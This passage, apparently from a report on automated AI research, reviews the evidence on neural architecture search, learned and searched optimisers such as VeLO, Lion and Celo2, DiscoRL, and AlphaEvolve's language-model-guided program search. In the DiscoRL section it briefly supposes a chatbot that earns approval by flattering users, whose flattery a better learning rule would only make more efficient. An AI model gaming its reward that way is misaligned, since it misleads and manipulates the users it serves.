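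The broadest audit, *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019), tested eight search methods on five image datasets. It compared eight networks found by each method with eight drawn at random from the same search space, training both groups the same way. In 13 of the 40 method-dataset combinations, the searched networks were worse on average than the random ones. The largest gain over the random networks on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 percentage points.

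Yang and colleagues then kept the networks random and varied the training recipe. The full recipe, which included longer training, blanking out parts of the images and adding more channels to each layer, improved accuracy by more than 3 points over the simplest recipe. That is several times the best gain from any search, though not all of it comes from training, because the extra channels make the network larger. With the full recipe, the best of only eight random networks reached 98.15% accuracy, within 0.25 points of the best published result.

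### Why the search mattered so little

Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random networks from the search space that DARTS uses. The networks' accuracy ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Picking the best of them would therefore have gained only about half a point, on average, over picking one at random. Retraining the same network with a different random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, so part of the ranking was noise.

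Random search does well in such a space because a few dozen draws will probably include a network close to the best. The chance that at least one of *n* random networks is in the top 5% is 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which reaches 95% at *n* = 59. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the top 5% starts at about 97.4%, less than 0.2 points below the best network in the sample, so a cleverer search has almost no room to improve on random search. Drawing 59 random algorithms would be useless in AutoML-Zero's space, where good algorithms are far rarer.

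The space was this dense with good networks because people had built what they already knew into it. When Yang and colleagues replaced the available operations with a deliberately poor set, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. The number of cells, which a person chooses, mattered much more. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) gives the related explanation that performance usually depends on only a few of the choices, and random draws cover those well.

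The audits are therefore strong evidence that these searches added little to what people had already put into them, but weaker evidence about search in general, because the search spaces left so little room for improvement. Yang and colleagues called for more expressive search spaces that contain both good and bad networks.

### Better scores and wider spaces

Some of the poor results came from how candidate networks were evaluated. NASBench-101 is a collection of 423,624 small image networks whose true accuracies are known. When Yu and colleagues ran ENAS, DARTS and NAO on it, the best network from ten runs of each ranked 19,552nd. They traced this to weight sharing. The ranking from shared weights had a correlation of only 0.195 with the true ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In a small space of language networks, the correlation was about zero.

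When they gave the searches the true accuracies instead, NAO's chance of beating a random choice rose from 62% to 92%, and ENAS's from 7% to 90%. The search strategies worked, but the scores from weight sharing had been too inaccurate to guide them well. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) compared weight sharing with random search across several spaces and found that the benefits of weight sharing were inconsistent and on average fairly poor. Much of the thousandfold saving in computation had come from giving up useful information about the architectures.

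The strongest evidence in favour of search comes from Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, who worked at Google and Waymo. They used a more careful form of weight sharing on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and required every network to run within a fixed time on a phone-sized processor. They tested three increasingly large search spaces:

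| Networks in the space | One random network (average) | Best of 250 random networks | Searched network | Best-known existing design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 74.1% | 75.6% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| 10<sup>28</sup> | 72.1% | 74.8% | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| 10<sup>43</sup> | 71.7% | 74.9% | 76.6% | 76.5% |

One search used about as much compute as testing 15 to 30 random networks, and it beat a random baseline that used roughly ten times as much. Its lead grew from 0.7 points in the smallest search space to 1.7 in the largest. This growth would be expected if the density of good networks explains the earlier results, because random choice does worse when a larger share of the networks are bad.

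However, the searched networks were hardly better than existing designs. In the two smaller spaces, the existing design had come from an earlier, similar search. Searching a wider space with less human guidance reached the same accuracy, which saves labour but does not advance the field.

### Successes in image recognition

NAS did produce image models that people wanted to use. In Li and Talwalkar's comparison, AmoebaNet-B matched the error of Shake-Shake, a human-designed network, with about a ninth of the parameters. The cells it found also transferred to larger tasks. Liu and colleagues used a small network to search for a cell on CIFAR-10, then used that cell to build a larger network for ImageNet that was about as accurate as the best result from reinforcement learning.

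The best-known success is EfficientNet, which Mingxing Tan and Quoc Le of Google published in 2019. A search found a small network that balanced accuracy against computation. Tan and Le then enlarged it with a rule of their own, increasing its depth, width and input image size together in fixed proportions. The largest version reached 84.3% accuracy on ImageNet and was 8.4 times smaller than the best previous model.

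Two years later, Irwan Bello and colleagues showed in *Revisiting ResNets* that much of this advantage did not depend on the searched design. They gave ResNet, a human design from 2015, modern training and a better scaling rule. The updated ResNet matched EfficientNet's accuracy and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on Google's chips, although EfficientNet still had fewer parameters. In the CIFAR-10 audits, too, searched designs lost much of their advantage when the alternatives were trained with equal care.

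### Searching for a better Transformer

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) started an evolutionary search from the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, and scored the variants on English-to-German translation. The resulting architecture matched the quality of a large standard Transformer with 37.6% fewer parameters.

*Primer* (2021), a follow-up by So and other Google researchers, searched over lower-level operations and used small language models as the proxy task. Two changes accounted for most of the improvement. One squares the output of ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The other adds a small convolution inside the attention mechanism, the part of a Transformer that combines information from different words.

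*Primer* is the best evidence from NAS that a search on small models can help larger ones. At 500 million parameters, the new design needed a quarter of the training compute of the original T5, a Google language model, to reach the same quality. At 1.9 billion parameters, it needed a third of the compute of a standard Transformer to reach the same performance on new tasks. These compute-equivalent gains of three to four grew with scale over the range the researchers tested. Squared ReLU, one part of the design, later appeared in NVIDIA's much larger Nemotron-4 340B, but most leading developers did not adopt the full design.

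Sharan Narang and colleagues, also at Google, gave one reason for caution in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They put dozens of published changes to the Transformer into a single codebase and trained models with them under the same conditions. Most of the changes did not help much. Those that did were mostly minor or developed in that same codebase, and the Evolved Transformer did not consistently help. Narang and colleagues did not retune the settings for each change, which may have hidden some gains, and their study came out before *Primer*.

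Nearly all the tested changes were human inventions, so poor transfer is not specific to automated search. A few of the human changes did transfer, including gated layers, which multiply two versions of a signal together and are now standard in language models.

### Why NAS lost influence

Researchers kept publishing NAS papers, but the designs had less and less effect on leading models. Much of the academic work moved to tables of results from networks already trained. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) uses such tables, along with models that predict missing results, to simulate a search on an ordinary processor. *CARL* (2025) reports a search on the DARTS space that takes a quarter of a GPU-day, and another that tests a sixth as many networks as random search. These methods make search more efficient, but the search spaces date from 2018 to 2020 and contain only small networks.

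The computation required is the most obvious explanation for the decline. Fully training one candidate on CIFAR-10 took Liu and colleagues about four GPU-hours. Meta reports that training the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 took about 7 million GPU-hours on much faster GPUs. At 7 million GPU-hours each, the 12,800 candidates in Zoph and Le's search would need about 90 billion. This rules out the original method for large models, but it does not explain why few developers continued with small proxies after *Primer*. Doubts about whether results from small proxies would transfer to large models probably mattered too.

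Another explanation is that the details NAS usually varied matter little at scale. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a Transformer's performance depended strongly on its size, data and compute but only weakly on its shape, such as the ratio of depth to width. NAS usually searched over similar choices. Other architectural changes can still make a difference at scale. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, are one example, and *Primer* is another if its gains hold in other codebases.

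The Transformer also reduced the demand for new designs. NAS was meant to spare people from redesigning a network for every new task, but the same basic Transformer worked for text, images and sound. Researchers found larger gains from changes other than architecture. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on about four times as much data as was used for the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same training compute and nearly the same architecture.

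These explanations overlap, and no experiment has separated them. The 2019 audits found small gains when candidates still took little compute to train, so NAS was not doing well even before large models raised the compute it needed. Leading companies now publish few details of their designs, so they may also be using architecture search without saying so.

### Fitting trained models to hardware

NAS has survived best as a way to make existing language models more efficient to run. NVIDIA's *Puzzle* (2024) starts with a trained model, creates more efficient alternatives to each layer, such as simplified attention, and trains each one separately to imitate the layer it would replace. A solver then picks the combination that should lose the least quality within given limits on memory and speed, and a final round of training helps the chosen parts work together.

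Applying this to Llama 3.1 70B produced a 51-billion-parameter model that handled 2.17 times as much text per second on a single GPU and kept 98.4% of the original's benchmark performance. The new model needed further training on 45 billion tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 15 trillion for the original.

*Jet-Nemotron* (2025), by Yuxian Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA, also starts with a trained model. It freezes the layers outside the attention mechanism, searches for the few places that need full attention, and elsewhere uses a kind that takes less computation. The resulting 2-billion-parameter model generated text up to 53.6 times faster than comparable models, with similar or better accuracy. The speedups were largest for very long texts. This line of work continued in 2026 with *LLMForge*, which searches for language models suited to small devices, and *Super Apriel*, which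 lets one trained model run at several speeds.

This setting suits automated search unusually well. Candidates take little compute because they inherit most of their weights from a finished model, and a program can measure their speed directly on the hardware. The best design also varies by chip, so having a general-purpose architecture does not remove the need for redesign.

These gains could feed into a self-improvement loop. If AI systems do research, doubling the text each GPU can produce roughly doubles the number of systems that can work at once, as in Eth and Davidson's toy example. But the faster model is no better at finding the next speedup, and each one leaves less waste to remove.

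### Failed, or priced out?

One interpretation of this history is that NAS failed as a source of progress. Despite large budgets, candidates that took little compute to evaluate, and years of work on better search methods, it often beat random choice by only a fraction of a percentage point. Human-designed training recipes improved results more. This interpretation fits the results in the standard image search spaces well, and rising compute requirements cannot explain them.

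The other reading is that NAS never got a fair test on the problems that matter most. Searches did much better with accurate scores, and their advantage over random choice grew in wider search spaces. *Primer* combined a wide space with a proxy that seems to have transferred, and measured in compute, its gains were several times larger than those from most single architecture changes. On this view, researchers could return to NAS as computing gets cheaper.

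Cheaper computing would help less if leading models also keep growing. A laboratory could test many more small networks, but the size gap between them and the models it wants to improve might not shrink. The prospects for NAS depend more on whether small experiments can predict which designs will work at full scale than on cheaper computing, and *Primer* is only one encouraging case.

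## Optimisers and reinforcement learning rules found by search

Some researchers kept the network fixed, unlike in neural architecture search, and searched for a better update rule to train it. A better rule would be especially useful in a self-improvement loop, because one optimiser can train almost any network. But Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, has been hard to beat. It and its variant AdamW were still the usual choice for language models a decade later, despite many proposed replacements.

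Researchers search for an update rule in two main ways. They either make the optimiser a small neural network and train it over many training runs, or search for a short program, as AutoML-Zero did.

### Optimisers that are neural networks

At each step of training, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change to a weight would raise the error. The optimiser moves the weight the other way and sets the size of the move. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, a 2016 paper by Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues, used a small recurrent network to compute these changes. They trained it by using it to train other networks and adjusting it to reduce those networks' errors during training. It beat hand-designed optimisers on problems similar to those it was trained on, but failed when they changed the activation function in the network it was training.

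Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, tried to fix this kind of failure with scale. For each layer's block of weights, their optimiser gives a recurrent network summary statistics such as average gradients, the current loss and the fraction of the training run completed. That network outputs the weights of a second network, which calculates the change to each weight in the block. The second network is kept tiny, with only four units in each hidden layer, because it runs once per weight at every step.

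To train VeLO, the Google team generated a wide variety of small tasks, including image classifiers, language models and autoencoders. They made random changes to VeLO's own weights, used each altered version to train a model to completion, and adjusted the weights towards the changes that gave a lower final loss. This took about 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip), roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

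VeLO trained models faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small test tasks. On about half, it was more than four times as fast, measured in training steps. A single run of VeLO also beat an Adam variant on more than 85% of the tasks, even though the variant's settings were tuned with 1,000 trials per task.

VeLO's advantage disappeared outside the range of its training. It fell behind tuned optimisers on models above about 500 million parameters, and few of its training tasks involved models even 5% of that size. It also became unreliable on runs longer than about 200,000 steps. When Metz and colleagues used it on a language model with 8 billion parameters, it did worse than an untuned standard optimiser.

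Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, independently tested VeLO on four tasks from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. They scored each optimiser on how quickly it reached a target, with 1 meaning the fastest on every task. For training loss, Adam scored 1.00 and VeLO 0.19. For performance on held-out data, VeLO scored 0.71 and the best untuned hand-designed optimiser 0.49. Rezk and colleagues suggest that VeLO did well on held-out data partly because it fitted the training data less closely and so overfitted less. Their verdict on VeLO is harsh, but people who train models mostly care about held-out performance.

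They also dispute the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. A user has to tell it how many steps the run will last, and this number matters a lot. When they set it to 75% of the steps VeLO had time for, VeLO reached one training target it had otherwise missed, but missed another it had otherwise reached.

### Lion, a searched program

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for an optimiser written as a short program that could use 45 mathematical functions. They used the same kind of evolution as AutoML-Zero, which several of them had worked on, but started from AdamW instead of an empty program. Good programs were so rare that the best of more than 2 million random ones was much worse than AdamW, whereas a few dozen random draws had been enough to find a good architecture in the usual architecture search spaces. Evolution also beat a search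 that used four times the compute but only tuned AdamW's constants.

Each proxy task took up to 20 minutes on one chip, and the whole search used about 3,000 TPU-days. The tasks that mattered were more than 10,000 times larger. To bridge this gap, the team retested promising programs on tasks ten times larger than the proxy, then a hundred times larger, and dropped those that stopped beating the baseline. The program they chose became Lion:

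| | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| Running averages kept | *m* ← 0.9*m* + 0.1*g* and *v* ← 0.999*v* + 0.001*g*<sup>2</sup> | *m* ← 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*, after the weight changes |
| Direction, *u* | *m* / √*v* | sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*) |
| Change to the weight | *w* ← *w* − η(*u* + λ*w*) | *w* ← *w* − η(*u* + λ*w*) |

Here *g* is the gradient, *w* is the weight, η is the learning rate, and λ sets how strongly each step pulls the weight towards zero. The table leaves out two small corrections in AdamW.

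AdamW keeps a running average of squared gradients, *v*, and uses it to take smaller steps when a weight's gradients are erratic. If the gradients keep changing sign, their running average *m* stays close to zero while √*v* does not, so the weight hardly moves. Lion drops *v* and uses only the sign of its averaged gradient, so every weight moves by the same amount, apart from the pull towards zero. Dropping *v* also saves memory. One image model needed at least 16 chips with AdamW but only 8 with Lion.

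The raw result of the search was much messier than this. It computed the sign by squaring a number, taking the square root and dividing the original number by the result. It also contained an unnecessary arcsine and hyperbolic cosine. As with AutoML-Zero, people had to work out what the program did and tidy it up.

Lion did best on images. It raised the accuracy of one image classifier by 2 percentage points, and in one comparison a model trained with Lion matched a larger AdamW-trained model using a fifth of the training compute. On small text collections, Lion was up to twice as fast as AdamW. But when Chen and colleagues trained language models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters on a much larger collection, they saw no difference in perplexity between Lion and Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. The Lion models scored slightly higher on average on other language tasks. Google used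 Lion in production for a model that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

### What happened when every optimiser got equal tuning

Papers on new optimisers often report large speedups, but their baselines are often weak. *AlgoPerf*, a contest run by MLCommons, tried to solve this by measuring how long complete training algorithms take to reach a set target on fixed hardware. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), which introduced the contest, attributes stalled progress in the field to the lack of a convincing way to compare algorithms.

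*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) reports that the two winners, Distributed Shampoo and Schedule-Free AdamW, trained models 28% and 8% faster than their respective baselines. People designed both. Five different entries were each the best on at least one of the eight main tasks. Searching for rules suited to particular tasks may therefore yield more than searching for a single rule that beats all others.

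Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) made the most careful comparison of optimisers for language models in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They tuned AdamW and ten rivals separately and tested them on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Changing only the learning rate in a widely copied training recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as many papers had claimed for a new optimiser. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best rivals were only about 1.1 times as fast and no longer improved scores on other benchmarks.

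Lion roughly matched AdamW in these tests and was at most 5% slower, but it fell further behind as models grew. Chen and colleagues had seen the opposite trend on small text collections. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, says that discovered rules need especially careful checks across model sizes, because a proxy task may not have the same gradient statistics or hardware limits as a full training run.

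Human-designed optimisers also lost much of their advantage, which suggests that AdamW leaves little room for improvement, at least for models of this size. The shrinking gains therefore don't show that search is worse than human research.

### Muon, the human design that spread

Keller Jordan and collaborators developed Muon, the optimiser that came closest to replacing AdamW, without automated search. They published it in 2024 after developing it in speedruns, which are public contests to reach a set loss or accuracy on a given dataset in the least training time. AdamW and Lion treat each weight separately, but Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. The update to such a matrix can be split into independent directions, a few of which are usually much larger than the rest. Muon makes all the directions about the same size, so that rare but useful ones have more influence. Calculating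 this exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication.

In 2025 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, using MuonClip, a variant of Muon. Wen and colleagues write that developers had not adopted new optimisers for real training runs, with this as the notable exception. But they predict by extrapolation that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW on a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the amount of data usually considered optimal for that size.

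These findings are compatible, because nobody has trained Kimi K2 a second time with AdamW. The model shows that Muon works at very large scale and that Moonshot thought it worth using, but not how much compute it saved. The extrapolation is also uncertain, because it rests on 16 training runs, none with a model larger than 1.2 billion parameters, and because rankings of optimisers are sensitive to details. A study from the same year by Semenov and colleagues ranked Muon behind an AdamW variant called Mars, and Wen and colleagues attribute that ranking largely to the study's smaller batches of training data.

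Muon also shows how well human researchers can design optimisers. They based it on an idea about the structure of weight matrices, which a search that makes random edits cannot use. Language models can use such ideas, and AI agents have since begun tuning Muon in the same speedruns.

### Learned optimisers in 2026

Work on learned optimisers recovered after VeLO, mainly because researchers gave the network less to learn. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) left the overall step size to the user and rescaled the network's output to a standard size at every step. They trained the optimiser for only 4.5 GPU-hours, on four image-classification tasks using 8-by-8-pixel images. The optimiser then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, a task about a million times larger, and did better than both VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW.

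That is several hundred thousand times fewer chip-hours than VeLO needed, although the chips differ. Metz and colleagues had predicted that the compute required would fall by several orders of magnitude, as it had in architecture search. There, the methods that used less compute found networks about as good as before, while here the method that used less compute was also more useful on large models. VeLO's failure to scale was therefore not a permanent limit on learned optimisers.

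Celo2's performance, however, comes partly from human designs. It applies Muon's matrix step to the learned network's output and uses Adam for weights that do not form matrices. Without these two additions, it still trained a smaller language model stably, but less well. Even with them, Moudgil and colleagues describe it only as competitive with Muon.

Two later papers had similar results. In July 2026, *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* presented an improved training method for Celo2. The resulting optimiser beat well-tuned AdamW on every task, but Muon had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion parameters. In October, *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* described an optimiser that was trained on runs of only 160 steps and could handle language tasks of 100,000 steps. Learned optimisers can now transfer to tasks far larger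 than those they were trained on, but they have not clearly beaten the best human design.

### DiscoRL: a rule learned from many agents

Search has produced a stronger result in reinforcement learning. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues) called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to basic concepts such as estimates of future reward. Two years later, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* still described as unsuccessful the attempts to discover reinforcement learning algorithms with little built-in structure. In 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Nature* that a discovered rule outperformed leading human designs.

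A reinforcement learning agent usually makes predictions that help it learn, and its designers decide what those predictions mean. In DQN, for example, they are estimates of future reward. The DeepMind agents also make extra predictions that have no set meaning. Their learning algorithm is a separate neural network, the meta-network, which takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and defines the loss the agent minimises.

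The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first the agents learn nothing useful. Hundreds of agents train in parallel, each in its own environment but all using the same meta-network. The system estimates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' later rewards, and adjusts it in the direction that would have raised them. After many repetitions, researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents.

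The search discovered the first rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. It ran on about 1,000 TPU cores for just under three days, which is at most a few per cent of VeLO's chip time. Disco57 outperformed all existing rules on Atari. The team then tested it unchanged on two collections of games not used in the search, ProcGen and DMLab-30, and on three separate games: Crafter (survival), NetHack (dungeon exploration) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). It beat or was competitive with leading algorithms on several of these. It also worked for agents with far more parameters and training data than those in the search.

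When the team added ProcGen and DMLab-30 to the search, for a total of 103 environments, the resulting rule did even better on games outside the search and reached about human level in Crafter. Chalmers saw a similar benefit from variety in 1990, when he used ten tasks instead of one. But the larger search also used about twice as much compute, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the extra environments.

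Oh and colleagues also found that the undefined predictions carried information about what would happen a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and how uncertain the agent would be about its next action. Standard algorithms do not predict these quantities in this form, so the search did more than rediscover textbook methods.

### How far could this kind of search go?

In a *Nature* commentary, the AI researcher Joel Lehman (2025) called the transfer to new tasks impressive but denied that the work puts us on the verge of self-improving algorithms that need no human guidance. He thinks the main advance was the search space, which was broad enough to include new algorithms and smooth enough that small changes could lead to better ones. People designed that space, and he thinks they would need new insights to expand it to include a radically different conception of reinforcement learning.

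He also doubts that the method can keep producing new ideas, because it improves a single rule through a long series of small adjustments. And a better learning rule will not solve some of the hardest problems, such as a flawed reward. If a chatbot is rewarded for approval and earns it by flattering its users, a better rule would teach it to flatter them more efficiently.

These are good reasons to expect this method to level off. They apply less to other kinds of search, and Lehman himself suggests that language models that can write code could explore algorithms more like a human research community does.

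### Why reinforcement learning rules have done better

One likely reason is that human-designed reinforcement learning algorithms left more room for improvement. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers often adapt these algorithms from other kinds of machine learning, even though they are not ideal for reinforcement learning. By contrast, when Wen and colleagues tested optimisers for language models, they found little to gain over a well-tuned AdamW.

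The rule also controls more of the training process in reinforcement learning. When training a language model, the loss is fixed and the gradient already gives a good direction for each weight, so the optimiser mostly adjusts the size of the steps. The DeepMind meta-network defines the loss itself, including what the agent should predict. Searching over more choices can go wrong in more ways, but it can also find larger improvements.

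Scale probably matters too. Atari agents are small enough that hundreds can train at once, so the search could score candidates on the same kind of task the researchers cared about, whereas Lion and VeLO had to be developed on proxies thousands of times smaller than the target.

Comparing DiscoRL with new optimisers is somewhat unfair to the optimisers. The published tests of DiscoRL involve games, and nobody seems to have shown that it improves the reinforcement learning used on large language models. Nobody seems to have tested it in an independent comparison as strict as the one by Wen and colleagues, either. Its advantage might shrink under either test, as the advantages of new optimisers did.

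### Searched rules that train their successors

Neither Lion nor DiscoRL was used to improve the search that found it. Lion's search generated candidates by random mutation, so a better optimiser could speed up the scoring of candidates but cannot improve the mutations. Learned optimisers offer a more direct route to self-improvement, because they are neural networks and need an optimiser to train them.

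In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), a Google team used a finished learned optimiser to train new ones from scratch. They compared this to a compiler compiling its own source code. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021), Metz, Freeman and colleagues removed the hand-designed optimiser altogether. They started with ten learned optimisers with random weights and had them train one another. About every three hours, the system compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimiser that had been training it.

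For the first few days the optimisers learned slowly or broke down. As they got better at training other networks, they also got better at training one another, and progress sped up. After ten days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores, the best ones outperformed Adam on the kinds of task used to train them, even though Adam's learning rate was tuned separately for each task.

This is one of the few feedback loops in the record where a learning rule found by search made the search faster. But the loop started from optimisers that barely worked, so early improvements were easy to find. The paper does not report how long Adam would have taken to train the same optimisers, or whether progress kept accelerating after they outperformed Adam. The procedure for selecting and replacing optimisers also stayed fixed.

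In a harder test in 2022, Metz and colleagues used about 4,000 machines to see if the finished VeLO could train a new copy of its own design. The loss fell at first, and the copy matched Adam with a tuned learning rate on more than half of the evaluation tasks. Then training became unstable and diverged. VeLO did train an older, simpler learned optimiser, which was still improving after three days. The team concluded that self-improving optimisers were not yet feasible, because training an optimiser was too different from the tasks VeLO had learned on. The attempt is more evidence of poor transfer than of diminishing returns, because it failed before anyone could measure whether a second generation would take less work than the first.

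## Program search guided by language models

Lion's search changed programs at random, and DeepMind's search for reinforcement learning rules adjusted the weights of a network in small steps. Since 2023, many researchers have instead used a language model to read a program and write the next version.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2023, established the approach. It evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and used the results to construct new mathematical objects and to pack items into bins more efficiently. It needed millions of samples from a small language model, and larger models gave no better results. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that evolves files of hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples and improves with better models.

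That last difference matters for a self-improvement loop. If a better language model makes the search better, a search that improves language models could also improve later searches.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

People supply a working program, mark the parts that may change, and write an evaluator that runs the program and returns one or more scores. Each cycle then has five steps:

1. The system draws a parent program from a database of scored programs, along with a few others that did well.
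2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background material, such as equations or papers.
3. A language model writes the changes. Each change consists of a passage of existing code and its replacement.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, starting with quick tests so that bad programs drop out early.
5. Promising programs go into the database with their scores. The database favours high scores but keeps some variety.

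AlphaEvolve used two of Google's Gemini models. The faster one wrote most of the proposals, and the stronger one wrote occasional better ones.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the cycle with an image classifier with three blocks of layers and 86.2% accuracy. The prompt contains its code and that of an earlier program that reached 79.6%. The language model's reply describes the network as too small, doubles the number of blocks to six, and replaces Adam with AdamW to reduce overfitting. Unlike a typical random mutation, this edit changes the architecture and the optimiser together, keeps the code working, and draws on other researchers' published experience.

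As in blind search, people choose the goal and it stays fixed. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* notes that users typically provide the evaluator, and that this can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions.

Selection also remains important. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) tested AlphaEvolve's design by removing all the scores from the prompt, and the result on one optimisation task fell only slightly, from 2.642 to 2.578. Filling the prompt with randomly chosen programs lowered the result to 1.429. The language model is apparently guided mostly by the good programs the evaluator selects, and little by the scores themselves.

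### Results and ablations

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the improvements were tiny. For instance, it lowered the bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method of this kind, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve found the new method by evolving a program that uses gradient descent to search for such methods. Over 15 successive edits, it changed the program's optimiser, starting values and loss function, and added random noise in several places. People adjust much the same things when they train a neural network, and most of the techniques were familiar.

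The team removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. In one version, the language model always started from the same initial program, so nothing evolved. Others removed the background material from the prompt, used only a small language model, or let the search edit only the loss function. Each change made the average result over three runs worse. The tests covered only two mathematical tasks and none of Google's engineering problems.

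Another version, which also performed worse, lacked the feature that lets the language model rewrite its own instructions, which evolve in a separate database. These instructions are a small part of the search procedure, and they improve during a run while the code that runs the search stays fixed.

### Savings in Google's own systems

Google first used AlphaEvolve to schedule jobs in its data centres. A machine that runs out of memory cannot accept more jobs, even if its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a new rule for choosing among the machines that have room for a job:

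*score* = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Here *c* is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. The sum of the two ratios is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job would use up both resources at the same rate. Measurements after deployment showed that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. It had been in use for over a year by May 2025, according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

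AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies matrices during Gemini's training, splitting them into tiles to make better use of the chip's memory. With AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing the tile sizes, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with a rule written by experts, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. The team ran the search on half of the matrix shapes that engineers used in practice and tested the rule on the other half.

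These two figures show why a large local gain can have a small overall effect. A 23% speedup saves about 19% of the kernel's running time. If that saving is 1% of training time, the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save only about 5%.

AlphaEvolve sped up an attention kernel by 32% for a model served to users on GPUs. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that standard design software independently found the same circuit improvement later in the process.

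### How many 1% cuts would it take?

Each 1% cut leaves 99% of the previous training time, so the number of cuts needed to halve it is

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69

This would take about 17 years at one cut every three months. A threefold compute-equivalent gain, the low end of what *Primer* reported, equals about 109 such cuts.

Engineers can run many searches at once, so 69 cuts need not take 17 years. But they would need to find enough parts of the training process that can still be sped up, and each cut would have to save time beyond what the others save. We can't tell from one result whether the sixty-ninth cut would be much harder to find than the first.

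Like the speedups from architecture search, this saving does little to improve the next search. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say the feedback loop takes months. They suggest training the next language model to reproduce what AlphaEvolve achieves with many attempts. This more direct route could improve the model's proposals, but they present it as a next step and report no results.

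### What Google has reported since

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year after the system was announced, reports that the system is now a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days, the system found better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small store of fast memory. Earlier efforts had taken people months. It also cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. The report gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. Google Cloud opened AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 and made it generally available in July 2026, according to an updated post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

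Deployment is good evidence that a gain is real. Google used the new scheduling rule across its whole fleet, and the saving persisted under real workloads. Few of the academic searches in this record passed such a test.

A list of successes doesn't show how often the search fails. Suppose engineers use AlphaEvolve to speed up five components by 20% each. Their report would look the same whether they had tried ten components or a thousand, although the average gain across all components tried would be a hundred times smaller in the second case. Google DeepMind also doesn't report what these searches cost or how much work people put into the evaluators.

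It is also hard to know what would have happened without AlphaEvolve. Google rarely tells us, but it does for the TPU circuit, where other software would have found the improvement. Klarna's result might come from a powerful search or from code that was slow to begin with. The labour saved is also uncertain, because the white paper says that optimising the Gemini kernel used to take engineers several months, while the announcement says weeks.

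### Searching for better training losses

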